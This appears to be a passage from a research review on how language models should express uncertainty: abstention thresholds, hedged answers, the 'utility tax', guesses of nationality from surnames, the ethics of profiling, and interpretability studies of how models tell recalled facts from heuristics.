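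Accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the models answered normally and by nearly 20 when they pooled their answers. The medium-sized model got about half of the questions wrong when it answered normally. Pooling and an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure each cut this error rate to between 35% and 37%. Under the instruction, the model abstained on about 20% of the questions and gave vague but correct answers to 5%. When it pooled, it abstained on only 7% and gave vague but correct answers to about 20%.

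Accuracy on the most detailed answers fell steeply for obscure subjects, while accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail leveled off. Yona, Aharoni and Geva conclude that models do know something about obscure subjects, just in less detail. They acknowledge, however, that vague answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Educated guessing may therefore explain part of the leveling off, and their test cannot separate it from knowledge.

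A vaguer answer can also show which part is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. They sampled 20 answers to each question about the births and deaths of prominent people, and found the most precise value that at least 16 shared. They then trained the model to give that value directly, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points in all four models they tested.

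Accuracy alone would reward a model for being vague, so Ellinger and Groh also scored usefulness. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A right answer scores higher the more precisely it places the date within a thousand-year span: 1 for the exact day, about 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. This score also rose for all four models.

On this scale, saying that the chemist was born in the 1890s has an expected score of −0.39, while "the nineteenth century" has about +0.14. The vaguer answer scores higher because a wrong answer loses a full point at any level of detail. But these results cover only people famous enough for Wikipedia's list of vital biographies. They may not apply to obscure chemists, about whom a model's answers can agree for the wrong reasons. Ellinger and Groh chose their training targets by agreement alone and note that a model can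 be consistently wrong.

The same idea works for longer texts. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making only the uncertain parts of a text less specific. A threshold sets how much doubt triggers the change, so a stricter threshold makes the text more reliable but less detailed.

### How accurate a guess from a name can be

The case for offering guesses is stronger if the guesses are usually right. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, tested this for guesses of nationality with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Given only a name, the model lists people with the same or a similar name in response to two prompts, one for up to four politicians, scientists or other public figures and the other for up to four athletes or entertainers. The most common nationality among these namesakes becomes the guess. If the model lists no one, which happened for 17–18%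 of the names, it guesses the nationality directly.

On 7,534 names from 99 nationalities, this method was right 81.7% of the time. The best of the other prompting methods scored 77.6%, and the best conventional classifier, which learned letter patterns from 60,000 labeled names, scored 48.1%. In Inoshita's test of removing the step of recalling namesakes, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.0%. Recalling namesakes seems to help because it can distinguish countries where people have similar names, such as Russia and Ukraine, while a rule about word endings would not.

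Accuracy rose to 85.7% when the method only had to name one of 14 world regions, and to 91.3% for one of six continents. A model with a confidence threshold of 0.9 could therefore name the continent but not, on average, the country. The most common errors included labeling Tamil names as Indian and Welsh names as British, which many readers would accept as correct but less specific, though labeling Belarusians as Russian or Jamaicans as American is wrong.

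There are two reasons not to apply the 81.7% directly to our chemist. First, the prompts ask for people with "this exact name or a very similar name", so the model may sometimes have recalled the person in the test instead of guessing. Second, the dataset has between 500 and 800 names for each nationality before Inoshita splits off the test portion, so small countries count about as much as large ones. The people users ask about are not spread so evenly across countries.

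### What it costs to withhold uncertain answers

If guesses can be this good, abstaining discards many right answers. Yona and colleagues (2026), who use "hallucination" only for confident errors, call this loss the "utility tax". They argue that developers have made models more factual mainly by teaching them more facts, and much less by teaching them where their knowledge ends. The loss is smaller when a model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

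In the published results reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task by measuring how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. Savage and colleagues (2025) got at most 0.79 from GPT-4 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues (2025) got only 0.68 to 0.72 from GPT-4o-mini on biographies, which are closer to our chemist example. These models are old, so current ones may do better.

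To estimate how many right answers a model loses when it withholds those it is unsure of, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution skewed high and scores for wrong answers from one skewed low. The two distributions overlap a lot, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. They then used isotonic regression to match the scores to the actual frequency of right answers without changing their order. The simulated model is therefore almost perfectly calibrated, and any remaining problem comes from its poor ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Finally, they raised the confidence threshold step by step and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

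The simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, including those it declined. About 12% of the answers it still gave were wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28% of its right answers, and this share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

The table shows the outcomes per 1,000 questions at an AUROC of 0.71. The fourth row is the case Yona and colleagues report, and the rows for other targets follow from the same two distributions.

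| Rule | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| Answer above 0.5 confidence | 723 | 200 | 27 | 22% |
| Answer above 0.75 confidence | 527 | 99 | 223 | 16% |
| Cut errors to 5% of all questions | 360 | 50 | 390 | 12% |
| Cut selective risk to 5% | 20 | 1 | 730 | 5% |

The model withholds so many right answers mainly because the 95% target is strict. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to losing one point per error, it withholds only 27 right answers and avoids 50 wrong ones. That is a reasonable trade-off, so the simulation doesn't refute the first view. But it shows that abstaining can't make a model with this level of discrimination both reliable and useful, because the model would have to decline almost every question to be right in 95% of the answers it gives.

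Hedging avoids this choice. In the fourth row, the model withholds 590 answers, of which 390 (about two-thirds) are right. If it gave them with a suitable warning, the user could decide which were worth checking. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, even though no doctor knows everything.

### Matching the words to the model's own doubt

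Hedges have to vary to be useful. If a model attaches the same hedge, or the same 60% confidence, to every answer, readers can't tell which answers are more reliable. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to express faithful uncertainty, meaning that the wording of each answer matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty about it.

They measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly:

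confidence = 1 − (share of the repeated answers that contradict it)

If eight of ten sampled answers are "Italian" and two are "Swiss", the confidence in "Italian" is 0.8. Only contradictory answers lower the confidence, so "1894" doesn't count against "the 1890s".

The doubt in the wording is called linguistic uncertainty. To measure it, they estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging by the wording alone. In practice another language model makes this estimate, which they call decisiveness. The faithfulness of a response is then

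faithfulness = 1 − (average gap between decisiveness and confidence)

where the average covers all the claims in the response. Suppose "The chemist was Italian" reads as 95% certain and "The chemist was probably Italian" as 80%. With a confidence of 0.8, the flat sentence scores 0.85 and the hedged one scores 1. A flat claim about the birthday would score about 0.05, because nearly every repeated answer would contradict it.

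Yona and colleagues score how well a model's wording matches its confidence. A model that is confident about most questions could get a high average by always sounding sure, so they average the scores evenly across confidence levels. On that measure, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5, and they report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Proponents of stating uncertainty think it is easier to make a model's stated confidence match how consistently it gives an answer than to eliminate its errors. Suppose a model guesses that a chemist was Italian. Its parameters may contain nothing that settles whether the guess is true. But whether it would say "Italian" again depends only on the model, so a developer can find out by sampling, without knowing the right answer. The developer can therefore work out how sure the model should sound on any question.

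The argument is persuasive but leaves two gaps. The first is that a model may not use the signal of uncertainty it has. Sampling ten answers shows how sure the model is, but getting it to express this in a single reply takes prompting or further training. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might instead learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

The second gap is that wording can match the model's confidence even when that confidence is misplaced. Users want to know how likely an answer is to be right, and they can learn this from the wording only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Faithful wording also doesn't improve discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, the confidence that users infer from the wording has an AUROC of at most 0.71. Faithful wording does let users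 choose their own threshold for relying on an answer. A historian who can check a nationality in five minutes and one who needs ten can make different decisions based on the same "probably Italian", provided that they interpret it correctly.

### Why a model with web search still needs to know its doubts

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's sense of its own uncertainty is more useful when the model can search, even though it could then look up the chemist instead of guessing. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as running searches, has to decide when a search is worthwhile. Without a sense of its own uncertainty, it may look up the capital of France and skip the nationality of an obscure chemist. It also has to decide what to do if a search result contradicts its own answer. It should readily give up a nationality guessed from the chemist's surname if a page says the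 chemist is Swiss, but it should doubt a page that gives the capital of France as Lyon.

Yona and colleagues cite several recent papers that found agents searching far more often than they need to. Tests that score only the final answer don't penalize this, and they can't distinguish an agent that searched only when it lacked a fact from one that searched for everything. A developer could avoid relying on the model to decide when to search by having the agent search every time and accepting the expense, or by writing rules about which kinds of question need a search. Yona and colleagues regard such rules as crude substitutes for the model's own judgment. Deciding how much to trust each search result is harder to avoid, because results can conflict with each other and with the model's own answer.

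### A wrong guess that never varies

Faithful uncertainty depends on the model's answers varying when it is unsure, but they may not vary when it guesses from a surname. Suppose the model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.85 and "Swiss", "Argentine" and "American" 0.05 each. If it samples directly from these probabilities, ten answers will all be "Italian" about one time in five. But researchers often sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Italian" rises to 0.99, and all ten answers agree about nine times out of ten. Later training can have a similar effect, as Yona and colleagues note, because it tends to make models favor their most likely answer.

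Such a model counts as certain, so the faithful wording is "The chemist was Italian", without a hedge. If the chemist was Swiss, the model confidently tells the user something false and still gets a perfect score for faithfulness. Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such an answer a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one", and describe these errors as "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

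The description is partly fair, because a person who confidently misremembers a date is mistaken, not dishonest, and can't express a doubt they don't have. But repeating an answer is weak evidence that a model is "genuinely confident" in it. Repetition shows that the model is unlikely to give another answer, which is true both when it remembers the chemist and when it knows only that Italian surnames usually belong to Italians. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, models confidently applied a surname pattern to strangers, which suggests that the second case is common enough to worry about.

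A model's internal activity also appears to contain signs of error that repeated sampling misses. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples on trivia and science questions. Measuring how much the answers varied in meaning detected these errors about as well as chance or worse, with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. But a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated the same errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. If a classifier can find grounds for doubt inside the model, then an answer that states no doubt leaves out something the model could in principle have expressed.

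It is also doubtful that more knowledge would cure consistent errors, which recur across samples. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Since larger models generally know more, knowledge alone doesn't seem to remove consistent errors. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers don't know what causes these errors and they tested trivia questions rather than surname guesses. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models have already stored many facts that they fail to recall, and more knowledge would do little to help with those.

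A second model can help detect errors that the first makes consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, and adding a classifier trained on another model's internal activity raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. This may work less well for surnames, because any model trained on a lot of ordinary text will have learned that Italian surnames suggest Italy, so the second model would probably make the same guess. Asking for namesakes, as Inoshita does, might reveal more doubt. If the model names six Italians, an Argentine and an American, the vote for "Italian" is 75%, even if the model answers "Italian" every time it is asked directly.

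Errors from surname-based guesses also fall on the people who don't fit the pattern, such as a Swiss chemist with an Italian name or the Belarusians whom Inoshita's method labeled as Russian. If the guess is stable, the model states it without a hedge. Search might not help these people either, because an agent that searches only when it is uncertain would not look the chemist up.

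## The case that an inference should not be presented as knowledge

A model that calls the chemist Italian because of his surname will usually be right, but it would have given the same answer if he had been Swiss. Supporters of the third view think the model should tell the reader this. For them, neither a high probability nor an honest "probably" is enough, because they also care what an answer is based on. Their view draws on early tests of language models, the philosophy of assertion and ethics.

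### The unhelpful-names test

In 2019, most researchers measured a model's knowledge by counting right answers. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the LAMA benchmark in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the word. (Inoshita's 2026 method for guessing nationalities, also called LAMA, is unrelated.) The larger version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in text, did about as well as a database that another program had extracted from text containing the facts.

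Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, objected to counting every correct answer as knowledge. They imagine a friend who claims to know a lot of trivia and correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, the friend guesses Italian. The friend has scored 50% without knowing anything about either actor. BERT gave the same two answers. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad, both French actors.

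To find out how much of BERT's score came from names, Poerner and colleagues deleted questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. They first removed those where the answer is part of the name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. Then, for questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death, they had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language", and then the same sentence with "Marais". For places, they asked about cities or countries instead of languages. If the right answer was among BERT's top three completions for either name, they deleted the question.

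Poerner and colleagues called the remaining questions LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". Kassner and Schütze (2020) report in *BERT-kNN* that the larger BERT averaged 30.6% on the original questions and 23.0% on the remaining ones. The effect varied a lot by question type. The table shows the smaller BERT alongside E-BERT, a variant that Poerner and colleagues built by replacing the name with a vector representing the person's Wikipedia page.

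| Fact asked for | Questions before and after | BERT's score | E-BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 977 → 415 | 72.2% → 45.8% | 85.8% → 81.9% |
| Place of birth | 944 → 728 | 21.1% → 9.8% | 26.4% → 20.3% |
| Date of birth | 1,825 → 1,825 | 1.6% → 1.6% | 1.5% → 1.5% |

The first row implies that BERT got about 92% of the deleted native-language questions right, twice its rate on the rest. No date-of-birth questions were deleted, since names don't reveal birth dates, and BERT almost never got those questions right.

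The remaining questions might have been harder, for example because they concerned more obscure people. E-BERT, which could identify the person, did nearly as well as before on native languages, which suggests that greater difficulty explains little of the fall there. It may explain more of the fall for places of birth.

The test doesn't show how BERT arrived at any particular answer. BERT could have learned both Jean Marais's native language and that Jean is a French name. Poerner and colleagues claim only that a right answer to such a question is not enough evidence of knowledge. Kassner and Schütze go further and conclude that BERT's knowledge is mainly guesswork, because BERT had trained on Wikipedia and still could not recall facts that a search of Wikipedia found. For example, BERT favored Oslo, Copenhagen and Bergen as the birthplace of the Swedish composer Hans Gefors, while the search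 found the right answer, Stockholm.

### What the test says about later models

The larger BERT has only 340 million parameters, so its scores are out of date. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three recent models on public figures and found that they recognized nearly all of them and recalled gender and age with over 97% accuracy. By Poerner and colleagues' standard, the gender result is weak evidence of recall, since a first name usually reveals gender. The age result is good evidence because a name is a poor guide to age. Even the least-viewed third of these figures were well known, so the result doesn't carry over to an obscure chemist.

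The test also assumes that a model either knows a person or doesn't. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for the same fact using different names for the same subject. Accuracy depended on which name the question used, but also on how often the training text mentioned the subject under any name. Models seem to connect a subject's different names imperfectly. A model might recall the chemist's nationality when the question gives his full name, but infer it from his surname when the question gives only an initial with it.

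### Asserting only what one knows

Philosophers distinguish knowing something from being right by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but doesn't know it. Guessing a chemist's nationality from their surname is much more reliable than reading a stopped clock, but it has a similar defect, because the surname would have been the same whatever the chemist's nationality.

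According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, people must assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for this rule, much of it from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any flat statement, even though the speaker never claimed to know. A speaker who responds with "Well, probably" has retreated to a weaker claim. And "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true.

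The most relevant evidence comes from lotteries, where a claim can be very probable without being known. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a given ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. Yet many people think it would be wrong to tell a friend flatly, before the result is out, that her ticket lost. Williamson's explanation is that nobody knows this yet. A model that asserts any claim meeting its confidence threshold would say it at any threshold up to 0.999999. If Williamson is right, raising the threshold does not solve the problem of flat statements that rest on statistics alone.

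The main objection is that people often properly assert things they merely find likely. Matthew Weiner's counterexamples are predictions and retrodictions (claims about the past inferred from evidence). A detective may say "He left by the window" without having seen it, and guessing the chemist's nationality from his surname is the same kind of inference. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey propose weaker rules, which require only that an assertion be credible or reasonable to believe. These rules would let a model say "The chemist was Italian" if the surname is strong enough evidence, a position close to the threshold view.

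Defenders of Williamson's rule reply that people who assert something they reasonably but wrongly think they know have broken the rule but have a good excuse. Yona and colleagues' "honest mistakes" are similar cases. Critics consider this reply too convenient because it defends the rule by adding a second sense in which an assertion can be proper.

Sanford Goldberg's compromise seems the most useful for language models. On his account, knowledge may be the default requirement, but the standard depends on what the people in a conversation can reasonably take each other to believe, including how good the available information is likely to be. Detectives and their colleagues know that they are reconstructing events. Someone who asks a model about a chemist usually can't tell whether it has read his biography, so nothing in the conversation lowers the standard. The user can lower it, however,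 by asking "Do you have any idea where he was from?", which invites a guess, instead of "Where was he from?"

### Counting the same evidence twice

There is also a practical argument for stating the basis of an answer. It doesn't depend on whether a norm for human speakers binds a computer program or whether a program can know anything, both of which some readers will doubt.

Suppose a historian has seen the chemist's surname and is already 85% sure that he was Italian. She asks a model, which replies that he was Italian with a probability of 85%. If she treats the model as an independent source that is right 85% of the time, whether or not the person is Italian, her confidence should rise to

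0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

If the model drew on a half-remembered biography, this calculation is reasonable. If it drew on the surname, she has counted the same evidence twice and should still be at 85%. In both cases the model's probability was well calibrated, and a hedge such as "probably Italian" would have matched its doubt. But she can't work out what to believe without knowing where the number came from. Asking two more models would make this worse if they also went by the surname, because three guesses based on the same evidence would look independent.

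Confidence scores don't distinguish inference from knowledge, because models can apply a surname pattern confidently. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, classifiers that read the model's internal state also failed to identify the resulting false answers.

### Judging a person by a group

A guess from a surname also treats an individual as an example of a group. This is mostly harmless when the guess is about a dead chemist's nationality, but less so when the person is alive and the trait is one people resent others assuming.

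Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that such an inference can wrong someone even if the statistics behind it are sound. Her example is Spencer, a waiter who believes a Black diner in his section will tip badly. He cites studies that found lower average tips from Black diners, and he claims to feel no ill will. Basu thinks he wrongs the diner even if his service is no worse, because people care what others believe about them as well as how others treat them. In another of her cases, a security guard believes a customer has stolen her purse but does nothing, because he dislikes his employer. Basu's intuition is that he has still wronged her, just as a cheating partner wrongs someone who never finds out.

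The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that profiling often fails to give knowledge. Someone judging a person by a statistic often has a moral duty, she says, to keep in mind that this person may be an exception, and while that possibility is open they don't know that the statistic applies. Critics doubt that there is such a duty. Bolinger (2020) focuses on whom mistakes harm, using the example of the historian John Hope Franklin. He was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. The statistics favored her guess, since all the other Black men there were uniformed attendants, but when guesses of this kind are wrong, they harm the same group every time.

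Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that beliefs answer to evidence and can't in themselves wrong anyone. A moral duty not to hold a belief that the evidence supports would require people to think, "The evidence shows this, but I refuse to believe it," which is barely coherent. They attribute the sense of injury to other causes, such as the racist attitudes that often lie behind the inference, or a failure in the duty to look for more evidence before judging.

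They also think that many of these inferences are weaker than they look. Here are the steps they distinguish, applied to the chemist:

1. Most chemists with Italian surnames are Italian.
2. An arbitrarily chosen chemist with an Italian surname is likely to be Italian.
3. This chemist is probably Italian.
4. This chemist is Italian.

The second step follows from the first. The third also requires assuming that this chemist is typical of the group or that someone picked him at random, and users don't pick names at random. People may be asking about him in English because he emigrated to Chicago, in which case the 85% is too high. The fourth step is also subject to the lottery problem.

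Names also differ in how much they reveal. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. According to the same paper, demographers use names to estimate the ethnic make-up of populations when records lack it. That use needs only the first two steps, since errors about individuals can partly cancel out in a total.

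Whether merely holding a belief can wrong someone matters less for a model than for Spencer, because a model's answer to a user is always expressed. Enoch and Spectre deny that holding a belief can wrong someone but accept that expressing it can, so both sides could object to a model that tells a restaurant which diners will tip badly. A hedge wouldn't remove the objection because, as Enoch and Spectre point out, "probably" can offend too. If a party guest thinks, because of your race, that you probably work for the caterer, you would still expect an apology.

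### Where inference turns into knowledge

The strongest objection to the third view is that most of what people know involves inference. A doctor infers a fracture from a shadow on an X-ray, and a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. It would be absurd to require the model to say, "I don't recall this, but the digits suggest it." Recalled facts can also rest on inference, since a biography the model learned may contain an earlier writer's guess from the surname.

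Evidence can also build up gradually. Suppose the model knows that the chemist had an Italian surname, a degree from Pavia, a list of papers in Italian, and a commission in the Italian army in the First World War. Together these facts would convince most historians that he was Italian, although each supports that conclusion only by inference. Nobody can say which fact turned the guess into knowledge. Requiring evidence about this particular person doesn't solve the problem, since his degree is evidence that he was Italian only because most graduates of Pavia are.

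This objection defeats any rule that bans a model from stating an inference without qualification. It doesn't defeat the view itself, since a blurred line between inference and knowledge still leaves clear cases on both sides, and a nationality guessed from a surname alone is clearly an inference. A more defensible rule would have the model state its basis whenever knowing it would lead a reader to trust the answer less or use it differently. The historian would treat the answer differently if the model had only the surname, but not if it had relied on an army commission. This rule is a matter of degree, like the confidence threshold, and it also requires judging what the reader already knows.

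### The answer this view recommends

For the chemist's nationality, the recommended answer is "I don't recall this person; the surname suggests Italy." The table compares it with answers the other two views might produce, using a confidence threshold of 0.75.

| Question | Answer above a threshold | Guess with its uncertainty | Answer with its basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | "Italian." | "Probably Italian." | "I don't recall this person; the surname suggests Italy." |
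| Decade of birth | "The 1880s or 1890s." | "Perhaps the 1890s." | "I don't recall this person; someone publishing in the 1920s was most likely born in the 1880s or 1890s." |
| Birthday | "I don't know." | "I have no idea." | "I don't recall this person, and nothing else I have points to a date." |

With the wording in the last column, the model makes a claim about the surname and leaves the reader, who may know that the chemist emigrated, to decide whether it applies to the individual. The historian can also see that she has learned nothing new. But "suggests" can mean anything from a faint hint to near-certainty, and a surname like "Lee" suggests several countries at once. Adding a probability would fix this, so the third view works best combined with the second. For a trait like tipping, naming the basis would only spell out the stereotype, and the model should decline to guess.

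*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can attach evidence to its inferences. The system uses GPT-4o to infer traits such as age, income and place of birth from a person's online posts, which is a threat to privacy. For each trait, it cites the posts it relied on and labels its evidence as grounded, weak, implicit or absent. Two annotators who didn't know which posts the system had cited rated the cited posts as supportive 85% of the time, against 33% for posts chosen at random. The inferences also depended on the cited posts, since removing them reduced the system's success much more than removing the same number of random posts.

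The researchers could run that check because they could delete the posts that contained the evidence. Similarly, a tester can change a surname in a question and see whether the answer changes. But "I don't recall this person" is a claim about what the model has stored in its parameters, and there is no list of posts to compare it with. The recommended answer is honest only if the model can tell the people it recalls from those it doesn't.

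## Can a model tell its own guesses from what it recalls?

Each of the three views depends on a different sign inside the model. Stating what an answer rests on requires a sign that the model recalled it, applying a confidence threshold requires an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and faithful wording requires a measure of how consistent the model's answers are.

These signs can conflict. The model has an 85% chance of being right about the chemist with the Italian surname and would repeat its answer almost every time at a low sampling temperature, but it doesn't recall him. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a language model's self-awareness as the ability to assess internally whether it has enough knowledge to answer accurately. A surname can be enough knowledge in that sense, so a model might have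 this ability and still be unable to tell the historian that it is guessing.

Experiments suggest that a model's internal activity indicates fairly reliably whether a name is familiar, but much less reliably whether the model recalls the particular fact. Educated guesses are hardest to detect when the pattern behind them is strong, which is also when they are most often right.

### How recall and heuristics differ inside a model

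Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL may have used heuristics for 510 of 1,209 supposedly recalled facts. Their method, PRISM, is meant to provide clean examples of each way a model can complete a sentence. It uses three tests. The first checks that the completion is the right type of answer, such as a place after "was born in". The second checks that the answer is stable, meaning it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings. The third looks for shortcuts by applying Poerner and colleagues' two checks for helpful names and by testing whether the model still gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the name.

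The tests separate four scenarios, shown here with completions by GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Right type of answer? | Stable? | Shortcut? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | No | – | – | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
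| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

For exact fact recall, the researchers also required a correct answer and a subject with enough Wikipedia page views that the model could plausibly have memorized the fact.

In 335 of the 510 suspect items, the wording of the sentence alone was enough to suggest the answer, as when a model completes "was born in" with "London" for almost anyone. The name alone was enough in 155, and both shortcuts were available in 20, so names could explain 175 of the 1,209 items, or about 14%. The filters detect available shortcuts but don't show whether the model used them. They also miss some shortcuts. For example, none of them caught GPT-2 XL linking an invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy.

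To compare the scenarios, Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing. They corrupted the model's internal representation of the name, which made the original answer less probable, then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. For exact fact recall, the most important states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as a sign that a model was looking up a stored fact. For heuristics recall, no single position was decisive. For guesswork, the important states were in the late layers, at the end of the sentence.

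Averaging hides these differences. When the researchers mixed the three fact-completing scenarios in equal parts, the result looked like exact fact recall, although two-thirds of the examples were something else. Earlier studies that treated every right answer as recall could have missed the same differences.

A small neural network with 50 neurons could also identify the scenario from the causal tracing results. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. This is evidence that recall and heuristics can leave different traces, but it doesn't show that a model can recognize its own surname guesses. The exact recall examples all concern real, fairly well-known subjects, while the heuristics recall examples all use invented names, so the network may have learned to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

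### The switch between answering and declining

Familiarity with the name also seems to determine whether a model declines to answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. It broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and estimated how strongly each feature promoted or inhibited the others.

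Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when it was given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue. When asked the same question as an assistant, it apologized that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

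Haiku can answer questions about Michael Jordan because features for known names and known answers switch off the "can't answer" features. To test this, researchers artificially activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified".

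A model can answer wrongly instead of declining when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. The known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline that question too.

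Haiku's answer was an educated guess. Karpathy is known for deep learning, and the paper is one of the best known in that field. His name had switched off the default refusal, so Haiku presented the guess as a fact.

The same mechanism that can let through a poor guess about a famous person can also block a good guess about someone less known. Our obscure chemist's unfamiliar name would leave the "can't answer" features on, so the model might decline to give his nationality even though it could guess it with 85% accuracy.

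The researchers examined only a few prompts, and some interventions didn't work as expected. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to see an effect, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A model may also say "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, such as the role it is playing. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku said it didn't know, but without that instruction it correctly answered 3√3. Features for role-playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response.

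Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signs in smaller open models, using many more names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then searched the models' internal activity for features that appeared almost only with known subjects or almost only with unknown ones. The best features worked across all four types. One responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and another to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

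These features also affected whether the models answered. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model decline to answer almost every time. Removing the feature's influence from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature seems to work partly by interfering with recall, since strengthening it reduced attention to the subject's name in the components that fetch the subject's attributes.

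A model may not report its internal signal of whether a subject is familiar. When the researchers asked the small Gemma model for a yes-or-no answer on whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature moved the model only part of the way toward "no".

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have guessed some of the attributes they counted as known. If it guessed a player's country or a city's language from the name, the player or city could look familiar to the model when it was not. They also searched for features that predicted wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found for confidence measures. It also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as reports that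 the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

### When the surname predicts the answer

Wang and colleagues tested what happens to such signs as a name becomes a better clue. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They used a probability, ρ, to set the strength of the link between surnames and attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, the program picked a value at random, with every value equally likely.

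At ρ = 0, a person's surname doesn't help predict their birth city, so the city is an arbitrary fact. At ρ = 0.9, anyone who has learned the link between the two can correctly guess a stranger's birth city at least nine times in ten. The researchers could therefore make an arbitrary fact guessable by changing only ρ.

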